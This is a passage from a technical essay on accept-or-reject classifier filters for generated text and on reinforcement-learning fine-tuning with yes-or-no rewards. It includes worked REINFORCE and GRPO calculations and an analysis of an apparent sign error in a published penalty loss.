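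Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and the share of false acceptances rose as the hard ones remained. The researchers then scored each correct solution 1 and each task with no accepted solution 0, and gave each false acceptance a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the tries carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. False acceptances rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gently for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. These models are old, but the argument applies to any filter that sometimes accepts bad text.

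To publish less bad text one has to lower $F/T$, usually by raising the classifier's threshold. The ROC curve plots $T$ against $F$ as the threshold moves, and Dorner and colleagues proved that, for a given prompt, the loop's accuracy depends only on this curve and the base rate. As the threshold rises, the number of tries grows without limit, but the share of good text typically levels off at

$$\frac{(1-b)\,m}{(1-b)\,m + b}$$

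where $m$ is the slope of the curve at its lower left end. The slope is how many times likelier a good text is than a bad one to get one of the very highest scores. If $m$ were 10 for the Plotto classifier, about 21% of the accepted sentences would still be bad at the strictest threshold. A classifier escapes this limit only if it scores some of the good texts above every bad one. Best-of-$n$ with a graded score approaches the same limit. For the same average number of drafts, it does no better than the loop as long as the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets flatter from left to right.

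A small trial may not show the limit, because accuracy after a few tries depends on the other end of the curve. On one school mathematics question, Dorner and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ was almost equally accurate with different classifiers up to three samples, but the results diverged after that. They concluded that one generally can't predict accuracy with many samples from accuracy with few.

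*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) predicts accuracy by modelling the classifier's errors instead of extending the accuracy curve. In a test with a simulated classifier, it used a pilot of 32 samples to predict accuracy at up to 8,192 samples. Its average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the curve. It was also tested on real software repairs, with a language model as judge and at most 16 samples. When the system accepted repairs that scored above a threshold, the error was 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the power law. When the system picked the repair with the highest score, the power law's error was lower by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

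### The price of a stricter filter

*Inferring the Reader* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes CAST, a system that writes stories one sentence at a time. A second model infers what each sentence implies about the characters, such as what they want or feel, and CAST accepts a new sentence only if enough of its implications match those of the sentence before. For example, if one character gives another a burger, the second probably wants to say thank you, so a sentence in which she does so is a good continuation. This filter applies a rule instead of predicting people's verdicts, but CAST still generates sentences until one passes. A stricter filter can reject more sentences in a row, so after 50 tries CAST relaxes the rule and requires only one match.

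Stories with one character have five possible matches, and CAST normally requires three. The table shows the results of requiring more. Self-BLEU measures word overlap among a model's own outputs, so a higher value means less variety.

| Matches required | Average candidates per sentence | Success within 50 tries | Self-BLEU (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 98.7% | 0.156 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 86.8% | 0.183 |
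| 5 | 56.4 | 40.2% | 0.187 |

The last average is above 50 because CAST keeps drawing candidates after it relaxes the rule. The middle row also shows how much the prompts differ in difficulty. If every sentence had the same acceptance rate, an average of 19 candidates would imply a failure rate of about 8%, but CAST failed 13% of the time.

Variety fell because repeating the previous sentence is an easy way to match everything it implies. One story began with Bob enjoying long walks on the beach. When CAST required five matches, the story continued with Bob going for a long walk on the beach, loving the sun, enjoying the sun while walking on the beach and liking his walk on the beach. Raising the similarity required for a match from 0.8 to 0.9 had a similar effect in stories with two characters, increasing the average number of candidates from 11.3 to 18.1 and self-BLEU from 0.172 to 0.201.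 The increases in self-BLEU are modest, and the measure counts shared words, which don't always mean a repeated plot.

CAST helps the language model write acceptable sentences by using the word-boosting rule from XFBoost, which raises the probability of words close in meaning to what the last sentence implies and lowers the probability of their opposites. With the same filter, this cut the average number of candidates from 11.3 to 3.2 and hardly changed self-BLEU. In the formula, boosting raises $p$. It also changes the distribution that the loop samples from, so the output no longer follows the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance.

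Mistakes add up when text is filtered sentence by sentence. If 7% of accepted sentences are bad and the mistakes are independent, about a quarter of stories with four new sentences contain at least one bad sentence. The mistakes may not be independent, since each sentence builds on the ones before it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reports that seemingly harmless errors in a classifier of partial text can grow into catastrophic failures as generation continues.

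### Good text that the filter rejects

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected solutions the lesser problem, since the program can generate another. That is fair if the classifier rejects good text at random, because the next good draft is as useful as the lost one. But if its mistakes are mostly on one kind of text, the program replaces that kind with something else, and readers never see what is missing. Suppose 10% of a model's acceptable stories have a gay character, and the classifier accepts 40% of these and 90% of the rest. After filtering, fewer than 5% of the remaining acceptable stories have a gay character.

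Toxicity classifiers did make mistakes of this kind. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traced them to the training data, in which African-American English and mentions of minority identities often occur in text labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such data may treat the dialect or the mention as a sign of toxicity. A language model steered with that classifier then tends to avoid both the dialect and mentions of minority identities.

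Welbl and colleagues tested an output filter along with other ways to make a model less toxic. The filter worked very well by the usual automatic measure. For harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 44% to 5%. But the scores came from a commercial classifier, and human raters often disagreed with it. After the strongest interventions, the raters judged that most of the texts it still scored as very likely toxic were not toxic. For a model trained only on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier flagged contained the word "gay".

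Filtering the training data also made that model worse at predicting some kinds of text. Its loss rose more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. With the output filter, the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss can rise only slightly even when a filter blocks most texts about a group. If a filter lets every text through at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can't rise by more than $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A filter that blocked each text about actresses 99% of the time would add less than 0.05 per token to the loss on a text of 100 tokens. A more direct test is to have people label texts about each group and compare the filter's true-positive rates.

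In a chatbot, a wrongful rejection may reach the user as a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two generations of a safety system. The earlier one added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. The newer one refuses 0.05% and, according to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adds about 1% to the computation. It adds so little because a small probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

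A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million exchanges. Some of those are presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower. The average doesn't show who receives the wrongful refusals. Students and researchers in chemistry and biology probably receive more than their share of them, because the classifiers are meant to detect text that helps with dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

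## How a sentence-level reward changes the model's weights

Fine-tuning is meant to raise the acceptance rate $p$, but a training program can't differentiate the classifier's label with respect to the language model's weights. Access to the classifier's internals doesn't help, because the label depends on those weights only through randomly chosen words.

### Turning the average reward into a gradient

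Unlike a single label, the acceptance rate changes smoothly with the weights. It is the total probability of all the sentences that the classifier accepts:

$$p = \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\,C(s), \qquad \nabla p = \sum_s C(s)\,\nabla \pi(s \mid x)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every weight. Nobody can compute this sum directly, since it runs over every possible sentence. But $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so we can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \,\nabla \log \pi$:

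$$\nabla p = \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\,C(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[\,C(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it by drawing sentences from the model, multiplying the gradient of each sentence's log-probability by that sentence's label, and averaging the results. This is Williams's REINFORCE rule without a baseline. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the gradient has one term per word, and the same label multiplies every term.

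In practice, a training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several texts for each from the current model.
2. Run the classifier on each text to get $C(s)$.
3. Subtract a baseline to get the advantage, $A = C(s) - b$.
4. Give every word of the text the same advantage, and compute the loss $-A \sum_i \log \pi(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$.
5. Average the loss over the batch and move the weights one small step to reduce it.
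6. Discard the texts and sample new ones from the updated model.

The program must treat $A$ as a constant when it differentiates the loss, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) specifies. Many programs divide each text's loss by its length, so each word in a rejected ten-word description has twice the weight in the loss of each word in a rejected twenty-word one. Peng and Sollami likewise apply one verdict to a whole description, although their published loss is not the REINFORCE loss.

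### What the baseline does

A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled sentence leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all sentences always add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_s \nabla \pi(s \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline $b$ changes how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Suppose a toy model can write only two sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a single weight shifts probability between them. When the acceptable sentence has probability $p = 0.6$, the variance of a one-sample estimate is 0.038 without a baseline and 0.0096 with $b = 0.6$. The baseline therefore gives the same precision here with a quarter of the samples.

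*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected reward, here $p$, as the baseline that gives the lowest variance. This is strictly true only if the size of the gradient is unrelated to the label. In the toy model, the rarer sentence has the larger gradient, and at $p = 0.9$ a baseline of 0.9 makes the variance 64 times as large as with no baseline. With thousands of possible sentences, the relationship between gradient size and label is presumably much weaker, so $p$ is a sensible default.

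Since $p$ varies by prompt and is not known exactly, programs estimate it from the batch. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average label of the *other* samples for the same prompt. If the classifier accepts three of four descriptions of a dress, each accepted description has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of 1/3. The rejected description has a baseline of 1 and an advantage of −1. Leaving out a sample's own label keeps the baseline independent of that label. Including it would do little harm, since with $m$ samples it only shrinks the average step by a fraction $1/m$.

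### The change in each word's probability

Before choosing a word, the model gives each word $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the model sampled word $w$, the derivative of its log-probability is $1 - \pi_w$ for its own logit and $-\pi_v$ for any other. With step size $\alpha$, the logits therefore change by

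$$\Delta z_w = \alpha A\,(1 - \pi_w), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\alpha A\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq w)$$

An accepted sample with $A = 1$ raises the chosen word's logit and lowers all the others. A rejected sample with $A = -1$ does the reverse. Suppose the model has three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and samples the first. With a step size of 1:

| | First word (sampled) | Second word | Third word |
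|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Logit change if rejected | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Probability after rejection | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Probability after acceptance | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

(The third row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The rejection doesn't indicate which word would have been right. The lost probability goes to words that were already likely, and the likelier ones gain more. The second word was 1.5 times as probable as the third before the update and is about 1.7 times as probable afterwards.

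Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that a penalty barely affects words the model is sure of. If "the" had a probability of 0.99 in a rejected sentence, its logit falls by only 0.01, so the model doesn't unlearn ordinary grammar. A sampled word with a probability of 0.01 loses 0.99. (Their formulas have an extra factor of $\pi_w$, because their loss uses the probability instead of its logarithm. Under that loss, rare words hardly move either.)

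The example changes the logits directly. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so a penalty on one dress's description also changes how the model describes other dresses.

### PPO and GRPO

Most developers use one of two refinements of REINFORCE, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both take several steps on the same batch and use clipping to limit how far each word's probability can move from its value at sampling. A word stops contributing to an update that would push its probability further past a limit, commonly 1.2 times the original value for increases and 0.8 times for decreases. PPO, which Ziegler and colleagues used, also trains a second network to predict the reward at each word, which gives every position its own baseline. GRPO, used to train DeepSeek-R1, instead takes the labels of all samples for a prompt, subtracts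 their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If one of four descriptions is rejected, each accepted one gets an advantage of 0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73.

If all the answers to a prompt get the same label, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a model generated 16 answers to each mathematics question. Nearly 45% of the questions had no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Feng and colleagues used these all-wrong groups for training by penalising wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them, and this improved on GRPO in their tests.

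### Training on accepted text only

With $b = 0$, only accepted texts count. Each has an advantage of 1, so its loss is $-\log \pi(s \mid x)$, as in ordinary training on human-written text. So REINFORCE on accepted samples is the same as fine-tuning the model on the filter's output, up to the size of the step. The filter returns sentences from $\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}$, which is $\pi/p$ on accepted text, and the average gradient over them is

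$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{acc}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[C(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes training with a yes-or-no reward as alternating between filtering the model's samples and fitting the model to those that remain. The samples have to come from the current model. If a shop collects accepted descriptions from the base model once and trains on them for weeks, the model moves towards the base model's filtered distribution instead of its own current one.

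On average, moving away from rejected texts changes the weights in the same direction as moving towards accepted ones. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the average gradient for rejected texts as $\nabla \log(1-p)$, which equals $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so moving against it raises $p$. REINFORCE learns only from accepted texts when $b = 0$ and only from rejected texts when $b = 1$.

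The equivalence holds on average for one small step, but training takes many steps with few samples each. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. Its accuracy on a single try rose from 63.2% to 74.1% with correct answers and to 75.7% with wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B, training only on correct answers did not improve accuracy, while training only on wrong ones raised it to 94.0%.

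### Which prompts count most

The factor $1/p$ makes no difference to the direction of the update for a single prompt. With many prompts, it determines which ones influence the weights most. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, while fine-tuning on filtered text maximises the average of $\log p$. If a program draws a fixed number of samples and averages over the accepted ones, the result is in between. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the weight on each prompt, from which these figures follow:

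| Method | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted texts only, filter runs until it succeeds | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Accepted texts only, 16 samples per prompt | 11.2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer one weighting in general. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under all of them, with $p = 1$ on every prompt. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, and the weighting seems to matter in those cases. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for a small model learning to navigate mazes, averaging over successes with 4 samples per maze beat REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and 128 samples. The same method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests.

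That method also subtracts a baseline, which seems important. In an experiment in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), plain accepted-only training did significantly worse than every alternative. One alternative used the same $1/p$ weights with a leave-one-out baseline, so the worse result was probably due to noise rather than the weighting.

### Accepted-only training against REINFORCE

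Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on mathematics problems, using four answers per problem and a program to judge each answer. The table shows average accuracy on three tests, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Accepted answers only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
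| Accepted answers only, with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, with clipping | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

With clipping, training on accepted answers alone beat REINFORCE with penalties on both models and came within a point of GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of randomness in the model's choice of words, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from.

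Xiong and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's weaker result mainly to problems on which all four answers were wrong. Each answer then gets a reward of −1, and the update lowers the probability of all four without a correct answer to compare them with. Removing these groups brought the largest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. But the explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives these answers an advantage of 0, and doing that alone didn't improve the reward.

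These verdicts came from an answer checker. With a learned classifier, accepted-only training would imitate whatever bad texts the classifier lets through.

### One verdict for many words

In the cap-sleeves description, only the sleeves were wrong, but REINFORCE also lowers the probability of the words describing the ruffled hem and the floral print. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a text led to its reward.

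Averaged over many samples, REINFORCE solves it. Let $p_v$ be the acceptance rate of sentences that continue with word $v$ from a given point, and $\bar p$ the rate for all continuations from that point. The average change in the word's logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \alpha\,\pi_v\,(p_v - \bar p)$$

Suppose that after "a ruffled hem and" the model writes "cap" 30% of the time, and that the classifier accepts 10% of those sentences and 80% of the others. Then the average acceptance probability $\bar p$ is 0.59, and with a step size of 1 the logit of "cap" falls by 0.15 on average. Once the model has written "cap sleeves", the classifier will probably reject the sentence however it ends. At each later position, every candidate word then has about the same acceptance probability $p_v$, so the average change to its logit is close to zero.

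In any single sample, though, the later words get the full penalty, and the resulting unwarranted weight changes cancel out only over many samples. Longer texts contain more such words and so add more noise. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, judges that giving every word the same reward is crude but works for shorter texts. Solutions to hard mathematics problems can run to 30,000 tokens, and AI agents that use tools may produce hundreds of thousands. If an agent takes one wrong action early on, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

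Rewarding smaller pieces of text reduces the noise. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a classifier that scores toxicity between 0 and 1. One version got a single reward for the whole text, and the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in when the reward arrived. The most toxic of four samples scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one per sentence. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence-level rewards, but the classifier had to run more often.

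Wu and colleagues asked people to mark the faulty passages in answers to factual questions and trained three reward models. One judged whether parts of sentences were relevant, one whether each sentence was factually correct, and one whether the whole answer was complete. Marking took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. Annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. This suggests that sentences are a practical unit for a yes-or-no classifier too.

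Zhang's survey counts 56 newer methods for assigning credit in language models. Some estimate $p_v$ directly by generating several continuations from the middle of a text and comparing the results. This needs no extra labels, but it takes much more computation.

Partial rewards can also help when the model never produces an acceptable text. Clay and colleagues' models failed to learn a film quotation that they almost never produced, so the researchers tried rewarding outputs by how closely they resembled it. With this graded reward, models could learn behaviour that was very unlikely at the start.

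## The published penalty loss and what its experiments show

Peng and Sollami take their fine-tuning method from Peng and colleagues and describe it as a policy gradient method. Both papers use a modified cross-entropy loss that doesn't match REINFORCE. On one reading, this loss makes rejected sentences more likely.

### The loss as printed

For a sentence $s$ of $n$ words, the average loss per word is

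$$\bar\ell(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in s} \mathrm{loss}_w(X_j, y_j)$$

Here $X_j$ is the list of logits at position $j$, $y_j$ is the target word, and $\mathrm{loss}_w$ is the cross-entropy loss for that word. Training minimises this average plus a penalty $u(s)$:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{RL}(s) = \bar\ell(s) + u(s), \qquad u(s) = \rho\,(1 - C(s))\,\bar\ell(s)$$

The penalty is zero for an accepted sentence and $\rho$ times the average loss for a rejected one, with $\rho \geq 1$. With $\rho = 1$, a sentence with an average loss of 1.46 has a total loss of 1.46 if the classifier accepts it and 2.92 if not. Peng and colleagues also use a decay factor, $\beta = 1 - 0.05i$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the counter $i$ goes from 0 to 20. While $\beta$ is positive, it changes the strength of the effect but not its direction.

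Peng and Sollami explain that sentences people dislike should "incur more loss". Training changes the weights to shrink the loss, and a cross-entropy loss shrinks only when the target words become more probable. Doubling a sentence's loss therefore doubles the push towards its target words, rather than steering the model away from them.

### Which words are the targets?

Neither paper works out the gradient of this loss, so the calculations below are not theirs. The classifier's label counts as a constant, which gives

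$$\nabla\,\mathrm{loss}_{RL}(s) = \big[1 + \rho\,(1 - C(s))\big]\,\nabla \bar\ell(s)$$

The effect of the loss depends on what $y_j$ is, which both papers leave unclear. They apply the loss to a generated sentence, which suggests that the targets are the words the model sampled. But they also call $y_j$ the "ground truth", which normally means the word in a human-written text.

If the targets are the sampled words, training makes every sampled sentence more probable, and it pushes rejected ones up $1 + \rho$ times as hard as accepted ones. REINFORCE with a penalty makes rejected sentences less probable. The model from the previous section gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples the first word and the classifier rejects it, a step of size 1 with $\rho = 1$ raises the word's logit by $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$ and its probability from 0.5 to about 0.82. If the classifier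 had accepted the word, its probability would have risen only to 0.68.

The average over many samples is no better. Suppose the samples come from the current model and all have the same length. The part of the loss that treats all sentences alike then has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline has none. Only the penalty is left, and apart from the factor $1/n$ the average step is

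$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[\rho\,(1 - C(s))\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\big] = \rho\,\nabla(1 - p) = -\rho\,\nabla p$$

So training lowers the acceptance rate, and a larger $\rho$ lowers it faster. If a shop instead draws one large batch from the base model and trains on it until the loss stops falling, the model approaches a copy of the base model that gives each rejected sentence $1 + \rho$ times the weight of an accepted one. With $\rho = 1$, an acceptance rate of 60% would fall to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.8)$, or about 43%.

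The loss is harmless if the targets are the words of the corpus's own next sentence. The model writes a sentence and the classifier labels it. Training then teaches the model to imitate the human-written sentence as usual, but sensibly gives extra weight to prompts where the model's own attempt failed. In the example, if the corpus has the second word where the model sampled the first, the probability of the rejected word falls to 0.12.

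| | First word (sampled and rejected) | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| REINFORCE with an advantage of −1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Printed loss, sampled word as target | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Printed loss, second word as target | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The method uses imitation rather than a policy gradient. The sampled sentence affects only the weight, so the model doesn't learn which of its own words caused the rejection. The method also needs an acceptable human-written continuation for every prompt. If the logits come from the generated sentence and the targets from the corpus, they no longer match once the two sentences differ. The model would then learn, for example, to write the corpus's fifth word after four words of its own.

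Peng and Sollami's description leaves the procedure unclear. They write that the loss is "added to each logit" before it goes back through the model. They can't mean this literally, because adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### A constant penalty and a swapped label

The January 2020 version of the paper by Peng and colleagues has a different formula, which adds a constant to the loss of a rejected sentence. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so this penalty would change the reported loss but not the training. Yet the January version and the October revision report the same results for science fiction. If both describe the same training run, at least one of the formulas doesn't match what the program computed.

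The labels in XFBoost's table of examples also conflict with those in its loss. So do the labels in the classifier's first training stage, where Peng and Sollami label a product's real description 0 and a borrowed one 1.

Suppose the program passed the classifier's output to the loss without converting it. Then $1 - C(s)$ would be 1 for the *preferred* sentences, so they would get the extra weight. With the sampled words as targets, the average step would be $+\rho\,\nabla p$, and the acceptance rate would rise. In the example with one large batch, it would go from 60% to 75% instead of falling to 43%. The swapped label would cancel the wrong sign in the loss, and the fine-tuning would work by accident. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but it would explain how a published loss that looks wrong gave good results.

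Peng and colleagues used a closely related loss to fine-tune the language model behind CAST, the system that writes stories one sentence at a time. They multiply the loss of a rejected sentence by $\rho$ and leave that of an accepted one unchanged. Setting $\rho = 1$ therefore gives accepted and rejected sentences equal weight in CAST, whereas in XFBoost it doubles the weight of the rejected ones.

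The targets for CAST are clear, since the program stores the model's own sentences with their labels and trains on them. The formula has the same condition, $\rho \geq 1$, which would favour the rejected sentences or at best ignore the labels. But according to the appendix, the experiments used $\rho = 0.001$. A thousand rejected sentences then carry about as much weight as one accepted sentence, so the method trains almost entirely on accepted text. This is a sound way to raise the acceptance rate, although it doesn't penalise rejected sentences. The paper doesn't explain why the value breaks its own condition.

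### A corrected loss

To punish a rejected sentence, the loss needs a negative weight on it:

$$\mathrm{loss}(s) = \big[\,C(s) - \rho\,(1 - C(s))\,\big]\,\bar\ell(s), \qquad y_j = \text{the sampled words}$$

An accepted sentence has a weight of 1 and a rejected one a weight of $-\rho$. Apart from the division by sentence length, this is REINFORCE with these weights as the rewards.

A smaller repair is to change only the sign of $u(s)$, which gives a rejected sentence a weight of $1 - \rho$. Rejected sentences then have no effect at $\rho = 1$ and are punished only when $\rho$ is above 1, so letting $\rho$ be the whole weight is clearer.

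The table compares the versions when the targets are the sampled words. The last column gives the average step for fresh samples of equal length, as a multiple of $\nabla p$. A positive number means the acceptance rate rises.

| Version | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020, constant penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XFBoost, labels as in its loss | 1 | $1 + \rho$ | $-\rho$ |
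| XFBoost, labels as in its data | $1 + \rho$ | 1 | $\rho$ |
| CAST, general formula | 1 | $\rho$ | $1 - \rho$ |
| CAST with $\rho = 0.001$ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Corrected loss | 1 | $-\rho$ | $1 + \rho$ |

The code would show which of these Peng and Sollami ran, but neither they nor Peng and colleagues link to any, and no public repository for either method has turned up. *Xiangyu Peng CV* lists both works without code and gives XFBoost as a patent application by Salesforce, the software company where Peng developed it as an intern. There is therefore not enough evidence to say that the experiments trained the models in the wrong direction. The formulas are still unreliable as instructions, because anyone who copies them into a program with the sampled words as targets will get the opposite of what they want.

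### The results on stories, comments and reviews

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, in two rounds. The first taught it to write like a given corpus, and the second used the classifier and the penalty loss. They then compared the sentences it wrote before and after the second round. The story corpora were Plotto, the science-fiction plot summaries and ROCstories. Two further runs replaced the norm classifier, one with a classifier for toxic comments and the other with a classifier for the sentiment of reviews.

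The clearest result is for ROCstories, where human raters judged that 58.5% of the sentences broke norms before the second round and 22.6% after it. That is a fall of 36 percentage points, or 61% of the original rate. Across the data sets, Peng and colleagues report reductions of 27% to 61%.

The fall on ROCstories is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if raters had judged only 50 sentences from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, a quarter of the observed fall. This standard error accounts for which sentences the raters happened to see, but not for how much the fall might vary between training runs with different random seeds.

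The human labels matter because the classifier also guided the training. A fall in the classifier's rejection rate could come partly from sentences that it wrongly accepts, so it is weaker evidence than a fall in the rate based on human labels. Peng and colleagues report both rates, as well as perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word and measures how well a model predicts a text. It can show damage to the model's general language ability, but not whether the penalty has the right sign.

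The results help narrow down what the program did. If it had raised the probability of rejected sentences, as the October formula does with sampled words as targets, the share of bad sentences should have gone up. Imitating the corpus doesn't explain the results well either, at least for Plotto. People judged 73% of the model's Plotto sentences to be bad after the first round, presumably because the plots in the corpus are full of crime and deceit, and more training on the same plots would be unlikely to lower that share. The program may therefore have used a different sign, label or targets from those in the formula.

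Another possibility is that the labels mattered little. Programs that sample from a model often avoid its least likely words, as CAST does. A model trained on such samples learns to avoid those words too, however the classifier labels the samples. If unlikely words are often the faulty ones, quality could improve even if a weak penalty pushed the model in the wrong direction.

### The results on product descriptions

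Peng and Sollami compared the original description-writing model, a fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version with the word-boosting rule. Raters saw a product's photograph and title and answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the description was accurate, attractive and grammatically correct.

Fine-tuning significantly raised the share of accurate descriptions ($p < 0.01$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance). Grammar and attractiveness stayed about the same, which is useful for a shop because a model could easily become more accurate by writing short, dull descriptions. The accuracy ratings probably reflect contradictions better than over-specific claims, because a rater with only a photograph and a title can't check whether a top is a homage to Thomas Burberry.

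Adding the word-boosting rule to the fine-tuned model improved accuracy slightly but not significantly. The rule had produced a significant gain on the original model in a test with 150 products. Peng and Sollami conclude that the fine-tuned model had already learned the effect of the rule, so the rule could be dropped to save computation. Dropping it may be right, but the evidence for their explanation is weak. The additional gain may be real but too small for the test to detect. The fine-tuning also used descriptions written without the rule, so the model could have learned the rule's effect only indirectly, from the classifier's outputs.

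### The missing control

Peng et al. and Peng and Sollami each compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before that fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was trained with the penalty, but it also had more updates, on more text, which alone can change what it writes. Without another comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall from 58.5% to 22.6% came from the penalty.

The obvious control is to repeat the fine-tuning with $\rho = 0$ in the XFBoost formula, so that the labels have no influence, and keep the prompts, targets, number of steps and everything else the same. If the share of bad sentences falls to, say, 50%, the extra training accounts for 8.5 points of the drop and the penalty accounts for most of the rest. If it falls to 25%, the penalty contributed almost nothing.

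Even that control leaves one difference, since a positive $\rho$ also makes the average step larger. With half of the sentences rejected and $\rho = 1$, the average weight is 1.5 instead of 1. To test whether the larger step explains the result, a researcher can keep $\rho$ the same and shuffle the labels among the sentences. The weights then have the same average and spread, but no connection with quality. If the real labels do better than the shuffled ones across several random seeds, the advantage must come from the information in the labels.

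The CAST experiment lacked a control, which leaves much about its results unclear. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 9,600 pairs of sentences, half of them accepted by CAST's rule and half rejected. On new prompts, CAST then needed an average of 11.1 candidates per sentence, down from 28.3. When both models wrote without the filter, readers thought the fine-tuned model's story made better logical sense in 68% of comparisons and the original model's in 21%, and the rest were ties.

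Selecting the training data produced part of the gain, perhaps most of it. On the prompts used for training, the original model needed about 20 candidates to find one that passed, so accepted sentences were around 5% of what it wrote but 50% of what it trained on. Training on this mixture with no weighting, at $\rho = 1$, would already have pushed the model towards accepted sentences. The weighting may also have contributed, since at $\rho = 0.001$ the 4,800 rejected pairs together weighed about as much as five accepted ones. Only a run at $\rho = 1$ could separate the two effects.

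### A sign error that went unnoticed

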